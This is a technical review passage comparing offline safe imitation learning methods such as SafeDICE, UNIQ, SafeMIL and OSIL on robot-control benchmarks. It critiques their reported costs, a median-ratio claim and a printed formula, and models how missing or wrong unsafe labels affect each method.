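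Only the SafeDICE and UNIQ papers report costs in their original units. In SafeMIL, "normalized cost" is a policy's average cost minus that of a reference policy trained with COptiDICE, an offline constrained reinforcement learning method that uses the true rewards and costs. A negative score means the policy had a lower cost than the reference, but a score near zero doesn't show whether it met the cost limit. On OSIL's scale, zero is the cost of a different reference, the Constrained Decision Transformer, and 1 is the maximum cost of a run.

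### SafeDICE in its original tests

The table gives average costs from Jang and colleagues' experiments. The ranking baseline is the one they call PPL.

| Task | Safe demonstrations | Cloning | DWBC | Ranking baseline | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72.0 | 184.4 | 190.0 | 229.8 | 154.9 | 97.6 |
| Walker | 56.1 | 152.3 | 105.6 | 128.5 | 68.9 | 77.9 |
| Quadruped | 97.0 | 178.1 | 167.2 | 169.9 | 148.2 | 130.2 |
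| Goal | 13.8 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| Button | 12.1 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 111.1 |

SafeDICE consistently led the other imitation methods, but it came close to the safe demonstrations only on Walker. There it closed 87% of the gap in cost between cloning and the safe demonstrations, and the share of its runs that broke the limit was zero to two decimal places. On the other four tasks it closed between 26% and 37% of the gap. On Button it broke the limit in 30% of runs, compared with 49% for cloning.

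SafeDICE's safety came with little loss of return on four tasks, where it stayed within about two points of behavior cloning on a scale of roughly 100. On Button, its normalized return was 71.5, compared with 88.6 for cloning. Jang and colleagues consider this drop desirable, because the safe demonstrations on Button also had low returns and SafeDICE is supposed to imitate them.

On Cartpole, SafeDICE lowered the average cost but not the CVaR cost, which was 404, compared with 393 for behavior cloning. Jang and colleagues attribute this to some starting positions making a violation unavoidable. That can't be the main reason, since COptiDICE, which had access to the costs, had a CVaR cost of 184 on the same task and broke the limit in only 6% of runs, compared with 34% for SafeDICE.

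### UNIQ at three levels of data

Hoang and colleagues kept 1,600 trajectories from the unsafe policy in the archive and varied the number from the safe policy. Each cell below gives the average cost, with the average return in parentheses. The last column is for a policy cloned from safe trajectories alone, which no learner in this setting could train. The cost limit is 50 for Car-Button and 25 for the other tasks.

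| Task, number of safe trajectories | Cloning | DWBC | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Cloning safe data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal, 1,600 | 42.7 (26.8) | 33.0 (26.5) | 36.3 (26.6) | 23.5 (20.7) | 26.0 (25.9) |
| Point-Goal, 400 | 48.8 (27.1) | 45.8 (26.9) | 46.8 (27.0) | 27.1 (23.4) | 26.0 (25.9) |
| Point-Goal, 100 | 51.0 (27.1) | 50.2 (27.1) | 50.7 (27.1) | 40.6 (26.4) | 26.0 (25.9) |
| Car-Goal, 1,600 | 43.4 (32.0) | 30.5 (28.1) | 36.4 (29.8) | 15.4 (21.0) | 23.6 (26.2) |
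| Car-Goal, 400 | 52.0 (34.1) | 47.4 (32.8) | 50.5 (33.5) | 31.0 (27.9) | 23.6 (26.2) |
| Car-Goal, 100 | 56.2 (35.2) | 55.3 (35.0) | 55.5 (35.1) | 53.1 (34.3) | 23.6 (26.2) |
| Point-Button, 1,600 | 92.9 (25.9) | 61.5 (22.0) | 66.5 (23.0) | 12.2 (8.8) | 29.1 (16.4) |
| Point-Button, 400 | 118.7 (29.2) | 113.2 (28.3) | 114.6 (28.8) | 19.1 (10.3) | 29.1 (16.4) |
| Point-Button, 100 | 130.9 (30.6) | 131.5 (30.4) | 128.6 (30.3) | 55.5 (14.9) | 29.1 (16.4) |
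| Car-Button, 1,600 | 132.3 (14.1) | 101.0 (10.1) | 116.2 (11.8) | 35.9 (2.3) | 56.7 (4.4) |
| Car-Button, 400 | 191.4 (21.0) | 178.0 (18.7) | 198.1 (21.4) | 65.8 (5.1) | 56.7 (4.4) |
| Car-Button, 100 | 223.7 (24.8) | 220.9 (24.1) | 232.5 (24.7) | 144.0 (14.0) | 56.7 (4.4) |

UNIQ had the lowest cost of the methods trained on the mixed archive in all twelve settings. It met the limit in five of them, and no other such method met it in any. SafeDICE helped somewhat when half the archive was safe, but with 100 safe trajectories it was practically a clone. DWBC was safer than SafeDICE in eleven of the twelve settings, the reverse of what Jang and colleagues found. (Hoang and colleagues gave DWBC a weight that falls more steeply for suspicious actions, which may have helped it.)

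On Point-Goal with 1,600 safe trajectories, UNIQ had a much lower average cost than SafeDICE and DWBC, but a higher cost in the worst runs. Its CVaR 10% cost was 101, compared with 95 for SafeDICE and 90 for DWBC. UNIQ had a lower CVaR cost than both in the other settings, but the figures for Point-Button with 100 safe trajectories are unreliable. For four of the six methods, they are identical to the figures for 400 safe trajectories, probably because someone copied a row by mistake.

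UNIQ did even better on the speed-limit tasks. With five labeled demonstrations and 400 safe trajectories, it had a cost of 0 on Cheetah and 13 on Ant, compared with 554 and 464 for SafeDICE. The safe trajectories had average costs of 14 on Cheetah and 19 on Ant. UNIQ's return was 7% below SafeDICE's on Cheetah and 4% above it on Ant.

### Whether UNIQ's lower cost is worth the lost return

An overly cautious policy can look good if it is judged only by its average cost. A robot that stands still earns no reward and, if nothing runs into it, violates no safety constraints. A developer could therefore reduce any policy's average cost by leaving the robot parked in some of the runs, but this would reduce the average return in the same proportion. A useful learner should reduce cost by a larger proportion than it reduces return.

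On Point-Button with 400 safe trajectories, UNIQ clearly does better than parking the cloned robot in some runs. Parking it in 84% of runs would reduce its cost to UNIQ's 19.1, but its return would fall to 4.7, compared with UNIQ's 10.3. However, parking the policy cloned from safe data in a third of runs would give the same cost and a return of about 10.8, which is close to UNIQ's.

UNIQ fails this test on Car-Button. With 1,600 safe trajectories, it had a cost of 35.9 and a return of 2.3. If the ordinary clone were parked in 73% of runs, it would have the same cost and a return of 3.8. The parked clone also has a higher return with 400 safe trajectories (7.2 against 5.1) and with 100 (16.0 against 14.0). UNIQ beats the parked clone in the other nine settings, though only barely on Car-Goal with 100 safe trajectories.

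SafeDICE also passes this test on Jang and colleagues' Button task, by a modest margin. If zero on their scale means no return, a behavior-cloned policy that stood still often enough to match SafeDICE's cost of 70.7 would have a normalized return of about 64, compared with 71.5 for SafeDICE.

### SafeMIL and the "3.7 times" claim

The table gives normalized costs from the SafeMIL paper, where zero is COptiDICE's cost. The ranking baseline is T-REX-WBC, the same method as PPL.

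| Task | Cloning | DWBC | Ranking baseline | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 118.4 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was much safer than the alternatives on Swimmer and Ant. Its lead was about 5 points on Walker2d and Goal1, and its 95% confidence interval on Walker2d overlaps slightly with SafeDICE's. The ranking baseline was clearly the safest on Circle2, and SafeMIL had the highest cost of all five methods on Button1. SafeMIL's return was within 7% of cloning's on four tasks, but 13% lower on Circle2 and 14% lower on Goal1.

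Burnwal and colleagues summarize these results by saying that SafeMIL's median performance is 3.7 times better than the best baseline's. For each task, they compare SafeMIL's normalized cost with that of the best baseline on that task. The ratios are 5.54 on Walker2d, 5.97 on Swimmer, 29.88 on Ant, 1.86 on Goal1, 0.51 on Button1 and 0.12 on Circle2. The median is the average of the middle two, 1.86 and 5.54. Choosing the best baseline separately for each task favors the baselines, but the 3.7 figure is fragile for other reasons.

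The main problem is that ratios need a meaningful zero, which the normalized costs lack. If COptiDICE's average cost had been 5 lower on every task, all the normalized costs would be 5 higher, although none of the tested policies would have changed. The ratio would fall to 1.9 (11.9/6.2) on Walker2d and 1.4 (15.3/10.6) on Goal1. If Button1 still counted as a loss, the median would drop from 3.7 to about 1.7.

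Cost ratios are even more misleading when costs are negative. On Button1, dividing DWBC's cost of −15.4 by SafeMIL's −10.3 gives 1.5, which would count as a win for SafeMIL even though its cost was higher. Burnwal and colleagues correctly call the task a loss, but they report a ratio of 0.51, which doesn't match the result of dividing the listed costs.

The ratios also become unstable when SafeMIL's normalized cost is close to zero. On Walker2d its cost was 1.19 ± 1.43, so the confidence interval includes zero, where the ratio is infinite, yet the Walker2d ratio is one of the two that determine the median. The differences in cost are more informative. Compared with the best competing method, SafeMIL's cost was lower by 50 on Swimmer, 25 on Ant, 6 on Walker2d and 5 on Goal1, and higher by 34 on Circle2 and 5 on Button1.

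### OSIL's results

In the learning curves Burnwal and colleagues present as their main results, OSIL learned low-cost policies on all six tasks, with costs comparable to those of the Constrained Decision Transformer. Most of the other methods also learned low-cost policies on Walker2d. The ranking baseline was generally safer than SafeDICE and cloning but less safe than OSIL. SafeDICE performed much like cloning on most tasks.

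OSIL's reported average over the six tasks is nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline's. This figure is more reliable than SafeMIL's because it is a single ratio of averages, which avoids dividing by a near-zero cost on each task. It still depends on the reference policy that sets the scale's zero. If OSIL's average were 0.10 and the baseline's 0.28, for example, a reference policy that was safer by 0.05 would lower the ratio from 2.8 to 2.2.

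SafeMIL, OSIL and UNIQ, the three newest of these methods, have each beaten SafeDICE and DWBC, but these papers provide no direct evidence about which of the three is best. The OSIL paper doesn't include SafeMIL, even though both papers use the same six tasks, and neither paper includes UNIQ. Scores from different papers can't be used to rank the three, because even SafeMIL and OSIL were trained on different archives and had their costs measured against different references.

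### Comparisons with constrained reinforcement learning

Jang and colleagues found that SafeDICE, which has only a few unsafe labels, was competitive with COptiDICE, which knows the true rewards and costs and should therefore have a large advantage. SafeDICE had a lower cost on three of their five tasks. On Button, however, COptiDICE's cost of 111.1 was higher than even cloning's 98.2, so beating it on that task is weak evidence of how much the missing reward and cost labels matter.

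COptiDICE also looks weak in the SafeMIL tests, where Burnwal and colleagues use it as the reference for the best achievable combination of high reward and low cost. On Button1, cloning had a lower cost than COptiDICE and about the same return. On Goal1, cloning had 1.7 times COptiDICE's return, but its cost was higher by about 10. So a method can come close to COptiDICE's results on navigation tasks without being close to the best possible policy.

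The true labels help on some tasks. On Cartpole, COptiDICE had a lower cost than SafeDICE (98 against 155) and a higher return. On Quadruped, its cost was also lower (130 against 148), but its normalized return was 87 against SafeDICE's 100. OSIL's comparison with the Constrained Decision Transformer would be better evidence that a learner can do without these labels if the transformer comes closer than COptiDICE to the best achievable policy on the six tasks, but neither paper compares those two methods.

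### Why SafeDICE's success did not carry over

Several differences between the papers could explain why SafeDICE did well in its original tests but poorly in later ones. The researchers proposed two of these explanations, and the rest are inferences from the published settings and results.

| Possible explanation | Origin | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The archive is poor even without the unsafe behavior | Hoang and colleagues | Clone the safe part alone |
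| Costs in the archive form a continuum | Burnwal and colleagues, in OSIL | Compare a two-group archive with a continuous one of the same size |
| The archive is too small | Inference | Cut Jang and colleagues' Walker archive to 200 trajectories |
| The learning rate is too low | Inference | Train on the DSRL tasks with 0.0003 |
| The gradient penalty is too strong | Inference | Swap the penalties of 0.1 and 10 between the papers |
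| The estimated unsafe share, α̂, collapses | Inference | Record α̂, then retrain with the true share |
| The program omits a term of the formula | Inference | Inspect the line that computes A_ν |

Hoang and colleagues' own data rule out their explanation as the main cause. On Point-Goal, SafeDICE's subtraction should leave the safe policy, and cloning that policy's trajectories gave a cost of 26. SafeDICE's cost with 400 safe trajectories was 47, so the subtraction must have failed.

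SafeDICE assumes that the archive contains only low-cost and high-cost trajectories, but it did poorly even when this was true. SafeMIL's archive contained only those two groups, and SafeDICE had a lower cost than cloning on just three of the six tasks. Hoang and colleagues' archives also came from two policies. A continuum of costs could make SafeDICE's results worse, but these results suggest that the assumption is not the only reason for its poor performance, as Burnwal and colleagues' explanation would imply.

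A small archive may have hurt SafeDICE in SafeMIL's DSRL tests. The archive there held 200 trajectories, a tenth of the smallest in Jang and colleagues' main tests, and a discriminator could memorize much of such a small set. But SafeDICE was also weak in Hoang and colleagues' experiments, where the main archives held 1,700 to 3,200 trajectories, so a small archive can't explain both results.

Burnwal and colleagues trained SafeDICE with a learning rate 30 times lower and a gradient penalty 100 times stronger than in the original. Both changes could make the discriminator's outputs barely distinguish safe from unsafe steps. SafeDICE can partly correct for this because it derives α̂ from the same outputs. In the merge example, if the penalty shrank the logarithm of each ratio d_N/d_U to a tenth of its true value, α̂ would rise from 0.44 to 0.92 and the policy would still never cut in. Nearly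 uniform outputs therefore matter most if they also rank the actions wrongly. Hoang and colleagues ran Jang and colleagues' program unmodified, presumably with the original penalty, so these two settings probably don't explain their result either.

The fixed η of 0.5 may explain why DWBC was usually no safer than cloning in the SafeMIL tests. Training DWBC with Jang and colleagues' eight values of η would test this. The fixed value doesn't affect SafeDICE, which doesn't use η.

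### Signs that the estimated unsafe share collapsed

A single overconfident discriminator output can push α̂ toward zero, which turns SafeDICE into cloning. None of the four papers reports the values of α̂, but the costs allow a rough estimate of how much unsafe behavior SafeDICE subtracted. If it subtracted a share x, the clone's cost should be a mixture of SafeDICE's cost and the unsafe demonstrations' cost, and so

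x = (clone's cost − SafeDICE's cost)/(unsafe cost − SafeDICE's cost).

On Jang and colleagues' Walker task, this gives 0.27, close to the estimated unsafe share of 0.30. The results are very different on Hoang and colleagues' Point-Goal task, where the labeled demonstrations had an average cost of 81.

| Safe trajectories in the archive | Share from the unsafe policy | Share SafeDICE subtracted |
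|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

These estimates are rough, since the average costs have errors of about 3. But the subtracted share falls as the true share rises, when it should rise too. A single archived step with a discriminator output of 0.94 is enough to give an α̂ of 0.06.

How Hoang and colleagues chose the labeled demonstrations explains only part of the shortfall. They labeled only violations, but some of the unsafe policy's runs stayed within the limit. Even with exact densities, α̂ could therefore fall below the unsafe policy's share of the archive. Given the average costs, at least 59% of that policy's runs must have been violations. With 400 safe trajectories, the unsafe policy's share was 0.80, so exact densities would give an α̂ of at least 0.59 × 0.80, or 0.47.

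A high unsafe share doesn't always cause this collapse. Jang and colleagues found that SafeDICE outperformed the other methods on Walker even when 80% of the archive was unsafe. The collapse also doesn't explain every poor result, because it would make SafeDICE equal to cloning, and on Swimmer SafeDICE's normalized cost was 143 while cloning's was 90. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so that difference may be due to chance.

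Recording α̂ would take one line of code. Hoang and colleagues also know how many trajectories came from each policy, so they could retrain SafeDICE with α fixed near the true share. If the cost on Point-Goal then fell from about 47 toward 26, the estimate of α would explain the high cost. If it stayed near 47, the cause would be the discriminator's other outputs or the training of ν.

### A missing term in the printed formula

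SafeDICE's cloning weights depend on A_ν = r_α + γν(s′) − ν(s), where ν is the Lagrange multiplier for the flow constraint. The appendices of both SafeMIL and OSIL omit −ν(s) and give the expression as r + γν(s′). Code based on that version would have a serious error.

Adding a constant to every ν leaves the training loss unchanged under the full formula. With the shortened formula, lowering every ν by 1 changes the first term of the loss by −(1 − γ) and the second by −γ, so the loss falls by 1. Because training could repeat this forever, the loss has no minimum.

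The safety information would also disappear. In the earlier example where a driver comes up behind a truck, archived drivers close in 40% of the time and safe drivers 10%. If the program stores a separate ν for each state, gradient descent lowers ν fastest for the next state whose incoming steps have the most total weight. It continues until the steps leading to tailgating have as much weight as those leading to a safe distance. Whatever the discriminator has learned, the policy then closes in 50% of the time, more often than the archived drivers. An error like this could make SafeDICE less safe than cloning, as it appeared to be on Swimmer.

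The omission of −ν(s) is probably only a printing error, at least in OSIL. Burnwal and colleagues state that they ran Jang and colleagues' own implementation of SafeDICE, and the original derivation includes the term. SafeMIL doesn't specify which SafeDICE implementation produced its results, so the term may have been missing from the code used there. A training log could reveal this, because without the term the loss for ν would keep falling instead of leveling off. Hoang and colleagues also used the original implementation, so a missing term would not explain why SafeDICE did poorly in their tests.

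## How results depend on the unsafe examples and the unlabeled data

In the benchmark comparisons, researchers knew the true cost of every trajectory, so they could choose unsafe demonstrations that were correctly labeled and typical of the danger in the archive. A developer has only the recordings that someone happened to flag. Some of those labels may be wrong, and entire kinds of dangerous driving may be missing.

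### How many unsafe demonstrations are enough

A small labeled set can fail because a hazard never appears in it. If a hazard occurs in a fraction p of unsafe recordings, a random sample of n of them misses it with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Labeled recordings | Chance of missing a hazard found in 10% of unsafe recordings | Chance of missing one found in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
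| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 200 | 0% | 2% |

A learner probably has to see a hazard more than once, so the real requirement is higher.

Tasks with a speed limit need fewer labels because speeding is the only hazard and it occurs during much of each unsafe run. Hoang and colleagues varied the number of labeled demonstrations on Cheetah and Ant, with 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories in the archive. The table gives average costs.

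| Labels | Cheetah: DWBC | Cheetah: SafeDICE | Cheetah: UNIQ | Ant: DWBC | Ant: SafeDICE | Ant: UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 311.0 | 550.2 | 0.0 | 470.5 | 439.7 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 578.8 | 553.9 | 0.0 | 494.5 | 464.4 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 823.0 | 575.5 | 0.0 | 507.5 | 506.5 | 16.9 |

UNIQ stayed within the cost limit of 25 even with a single label. By the mixture formula, a clone of either archive would have a cost of about 500. SafeDICE was therefore no better than a clone on Cheetah at any of the three sizes, and its small advantage on Ant disappeared with only one label. On Cheetah, DWBC was better than a clone when it had ten labels but worse when it had five.

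With one labeled unsafe recording, DWBC's cost on Cheetah was higher than the unsafe policy's average of 627. Its return of 3,721 was also well above the averages of the two policies that produced the archive (3,027 and 2,751). DWBC probably learned to avoid behavior like that one recording and copied the fastest runs instead.

Jang and colleagues found SafeDICE much more robust on Walker, which also has a speed limit. As they reduced the number of labels from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew. The ranking baseline kept up with SafeDICE only when labels were plentiful. DWBC's results hardly depended on the number of labels but were always worse than SafeDICE's. The method that penalizes the likelihood of unsafe actions often degenerated when labels were few and did poorly even with 50.

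In navigation tasks, where hazards are more varied, more labels generally lowered the cost of every method. Hoang and colleagues trained on Point-Goal and Car-Goal with 25 to 500 unsafe demonstrations, and UNIQ's cost improved the most. With enough labels, it was lower than that of a policy cloned from safe trajectories alone. However, 500 labels is a lot for an archive of 2,000 trajectories, of which only 400 are safe.

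Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on Point-Circle2 with 50, 20, 10 and 5 labeled unsafe demonstrations. OSIL's performance declined gradually as the sets got smaller, but it outperformed the other methods at every size. They attribute the decline to the smaller sets covering fewer kinds of unsafe behavior.

### When a hazard has no labels

Collecting more labels doesn't help with a hazard that their source never records. Red-light cameras, for example, don't record tailgating.

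Suppose the archive is 60% safe driving, 20% hazard A and 20% hazard B, with no overlap between them, and all the labels show A. The largest share that SafeDICE can subtract is 20%, at which point A is gone. The remainder is 0.6 safe driving and 0.2 hazard B, so after rescaling,

unsafe share = 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 25%.

Perfect subtraction reduces the unsafe share from 40% to 25% but raises hazard B's share from 20% to 25%. If B's cost is more than four times A's, the new policy has a higher expected cost than one trained by plain behavior cloning.

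The other methods that learn from unsafe labels have the same problem. The ratio d_N/d_U is zero for both hazard B and safe driving, so DWBC gives them equal weights, UNIQ equal rewards, and the cost models equal costs. These methods could distinguish B from safe driving only if B resembles A. If A is cutting in and B is tailgating, for example, a neural network might learn from A that small gaps are dangerous and apply this to B.

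Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that OSIL may fail to avoid unsafe behaviors missing from its labeled set. They also warn that the policy can inherit the biases of the people who choose the unsafe examples.

### Labels in the wrong proportions

A hazard can also be present in the labeled set but too rare there. In the two-hazard example, suppose a fraction q of the labels show A and the rest show B. SafeDICE then subtracts the smaller of 0.2/q and 0.2/(1 − q), because it must stop once either hazard has been fully removed. With large bags, SafeMIL assigns a cost of 1 to any behavior that is more common in the labeled set than in the archive.

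| Labels showing A and B | Unsafe share after SafeDICE's subtraction | SafeMIL's cost for hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 23% | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 25% | 0 |

SafeMIL's cost function still works with a moderate imbalance, but it classifies B as safe once B makes up less than 20% of the labels. SafeDICE fails to remove some unsafe behavior whenever the proportions in the labels differ from those in the archive.

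Jang and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch with two unsafe policies, which they mixed in different proportions in the labeled and unlabeled data. SafeDICE avoided the unsafe behavior completely, while the other methods either kept some of it or didn't fully recover the safe route. This is better than the calculation predicts. But they show the result in a drawing where darker arrows mark more likely actions, so a small remaining probability of unsafe actions would be hard to see. They also ran this test only in a small gridworld, where a learner can count visits to each square instead of estimating the densities with a neural network.

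### Whether the archive splits into two groups

Burnwal and colleagues object to SafeDICE because the archive contains a range of costs. That range doesn't by itself invalidate the mixture equation, which describes the archive's overall distribution, not individual drivers.

Suppose a third of the drivers at the merge are careful and cut in 5% of the time, a third are reckless and cut in 70% of the time, and the other third are in between. If the in-between drivers act like careful drivers half the time and reckless ones the other half, the archive is still an exact two-part mixture, with α = 0.5. SafeDICE would work as well as before, even though a third of the drivers have intermediate costs.

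The objection does hold if the in-between drivers do something different. Suppose the speed limit is 60 km/h, and the three groups drive at 50, 65 and 80. If all the labeled examples show cars at 80, subtraction removes those and leaves half the remaining drivers speeding at 65. Driving at 65 is then an unlabeled hazard, like B in the earlier example. So the dispute is largely about whether the labels include mild violations as well as severe ones.

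Burnwal and colleagues drew OSIL's labeled unsafe examples from the 30% of trajectories with the highest costs, so the examples mostly left out milder violations. OSIL still learned low-cost policies, so its cost model probably generalized from severe violations to milder ones. For example, a network trained on cars at speeds of 50 and 80 might well give a speed of 65 a cost in between. But SafeDICE's discriminator is also a neural network and could generalize in the same way, so this doesn't explain why OSIL did so much better than SafeDICE.

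Burnwal and colleagues' SafeMIL experiments can't settle the dispute, because their archive contained only the two extremes.

### How bad the archive can be

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on Walker with four mixes of safe and unsafe trajectories in the unlabeled data: 250 safe and 1,000 unsafe, 500 and 1,000, 1,000 and 500, and 1,000 and 250. The unsafe share ranged from 80% to 20%, and SafeDICE outperformed the other methods in all four cases. They conclude that it works regardless of the ratio, but Hoang and colleagues found otherwise on navigation tasks, where SafeDICE behaved almost like behavior cloning as the unlabeled data got worse.

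An error in estimating the unsafe share does more damage when more of the archive is unsafe. If SafeDICE's estimate is 10 percentage points below the true share α, the unsafe share left after subtraction is 0.1/(1 − α + 0.1). That is 11% when α is 0.2, 33% when α is 0.8, and 63% when α is 0.94, the highest share Hoang and colleagues tested. SafeDICE could therefore do well on Walker and badly elsewhere if its estimate happened to be more accurate on Walker.

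Hoang and colleagues also compared UNIQ with SafeDICE on Jang and colleagues' original Goal and Button data. They built an unlabeled archive from 300 safe and 1,200 unsafe trajectories, and used another 100 unsafe trajectories as the labeled examples. UNIQ had a lower cost than SafeDICE on both tasks, so its advantage in the main experiments doesn't come only from using different data.

They also tested another preference-based method, inverse preference learning (IPL), training it to prefer archived trajectories to unsafe ones. They attribute its poor results to the many pairs in which both trajectories were unsafe. Such pairs could explain why IPL was as bad as a clone, but not why it was worse. On Car-Button with a half-safe archive, IPL had a cost of 166, compared with 132 for the clone.

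### Wrong labels

Suppose a fraction w of the labeled set consists of random recordings from the archive. The ratio that the learner estimates then changes from d_N/d_U to

(1 − w) d_N/d_U + w.

This brings the ratios closer together but keeps their order, so cutting in still ranks as the least safe action at the merge. The table shows the effect on each method, assuming unlimited data and a true unsafe share of 0.4. The last column is the largest possible difference in average cost between SafeMIL's unsafe and unlabeled bags, relative to the largest possible difference with correct labels.

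| Wrong labels | DWBC with η = 0.4: cut in | SafeDICE: cut in | SafeMIL: cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 8% | 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 18% | 0% | 50% |

SafeDICE learns the same policy in every row. Its estimate α̂ rises from 0.44 to 0.61, which exactly offsets the dilution of the labels. SafeMIL's best cost function doesn't change either, though a smaller gap is harder to detect with few demonstrations. DWBC gets worse because its η stays fixed.

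Wrong labels hurt performance when data is limited. Burnwal and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% and 50% of the unsafe demonstrations on Point-Circle2 with trajectories from the archive, and OSIL's performance fell as the share rose. They compared OSIL with the other methods at 20%, and it still did best. Part of the decline would occur even without the wrong labels, because replacing half of a set of 50 leaves only 25 deliberately chosen unsafe demonstrations.

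Random labeling errors do the least harm, but reviewers are more likely to repeat the same mistake, for instance by marking hard braking as reckless when the driver was avoiding a collision. Suppose such stops are 1% of the archive and 20% of the labels, and 40% of the archive is truly unsafe. SafeDICE can then subtract the labeled distribution with a weight of at most 0.01/0.20, or 5%, because a larger weight would make the share of hard braking negative. The resulting policy never brakes hard, and 38% of its behavior is still unsafe.

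### When the unsafe set includes poor performance

Unsafe recordings often show poor driving of other kinds too. A driver who crashes may also have been lost or driving erratically.

Burnwal and colleagues give two reasons why no method learned a safe policy once both datasets included low-reward trajectories. First, a few demonstrations can't cover all the ways a robot can earn a low reward, such as standing still, going back and forth, circling, or heading anywhere but toward the goal. Second, the unlabeled data then contains nearly every kind of trajectory, and without rewards or costs the learner can't tell which ones to imitate.

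The mix of dangerous and ineffective behavior in the labeled examples may matter even more. On Point-Circle2, about a quarter of the full dataset falls outside OSIL's usual high-reward filter. Suppose the archive is 45% good behavior, 30% dangerous and 25% ineffective. If the labeled examples are half dangerous and half ineffective, SafeDICE's subtraction works fairly well, and the remainder is 10% dangerous. But if only a quarter of them are dangerous, the subtraction stops once the ineffective behavior is gone, and the remainder is 32.5% dangerous, slightly more than the original 30%.

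SafeMIL's cost function also fails in this second case. It assigns dangerous behavior a cost of zero because that behavior makes up a smaller share of the labels (25%) than of the archive (30%).

This matches the experiment, in which all the methods tended toward high-return behavior but remained unsafe. Burnwal and colleagues report that high-cost behavior was underrepresented in the labeled set. They consider the problem outside OSIL's intended setting and leave it to future work. A developer could reduce it by labeling danger and poor performance separately, so that ineffective driving doesn't crowd out the dangerous examples.

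### Smaller archives

Burnwal and colleagues also trained OSIL on Point-Circle2 with 100, 200, 500 and all 673 archived trajectories, using 50 unsafe demonstrations each time. Its performance fell gradually as the archive shrank, but it outperformed the other methods at every size.

Even if its unsafe share stays the same, a smaller archive gives the learner less ordinary behavior to compare with the unsafe demonstrations and leaves more situations without any example to copy. Burnwal and colleagues warn that the policy may "hallucinate" actions in states that the archive covers poorly. A larger archive helps with both problems, but the learner still can't tell that hazard B is dangerous if no labeled demonstration shows it.

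### Safe actions inside unsafe recordings

Unsafe drivers behave like safe drivers most of the time. In the nine-minute recording that ends with a red-light violation, eight minutes are lawful. If all unsafe recordings are like this and α is 0.4, lawful driving makes up 89% of the labeled set and 96% of the archive. The ratio d_N/d_U is therefore 0.93 for lawful driving and 2.5 for the violation. Subtracting 0.4 d_N from d_U removes the violation and leaves only lawful driving, so with enough data the shared behavior does no harm.

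Five labeled recordings contain 40 minutes of lawful driving on at most five routes. The routes could then be easier for a discriminator to learn than the violations, in which case it would mark ordinary driving on those roads as unsafe. This is another reason small labeled sets can fail, even when they include every hazard.

The methods treat shared behavior differently. The table covers an action that safe and unsafe drivers take equally often in the same states, again with exact densities.

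| Method | Treatment of the shared action |
|---|---|
| DWBC | A weight of 1 − η, which still gives the safe policy if η = α |
| SafeDICE | A weight of 1, the same as in plain cloning |
| UNIQ | A reward that depends on how often the policy already takes the action |
| SafeMIL | A cost that the comparison leaves undetermined |
| OSIL | The same undetermined cost, which nearby violations can raise |

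With the squared penalty as its regularizer, UNIQ's reward is (d_π − d_N)/(2 d_U). The reward is negative when the policy takes a shared action less often than the unsafe drivers do, which lowers the rate further, and positive when the policy takes it more often, which raises the rate further. UNIQ can therefore move the policy away from good behavior in either direction, limited only by the entropy term and cloning from the archive.

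In SafeMIL, the shared action is equally common in both kinds of bags, so it has no true effect on the score difference. Chance differences between the samples therefore determine its cost. This does little harm if every trajectory contains the action equally often, because it then adds the same amount to every total. In OSIL, the contrastive loss can also add part of a nearby violation's cost.

Jang and colleagues designed a gridworld in which the safe and unsafe policies behave alike in some places, but the safe one reaches the goal by going right and the unsafe one by going down. SafeDICE and their ranking baseline both learned the safe route. DWBC came close only at certain values of η, and plain behavior cloning followed both routes.
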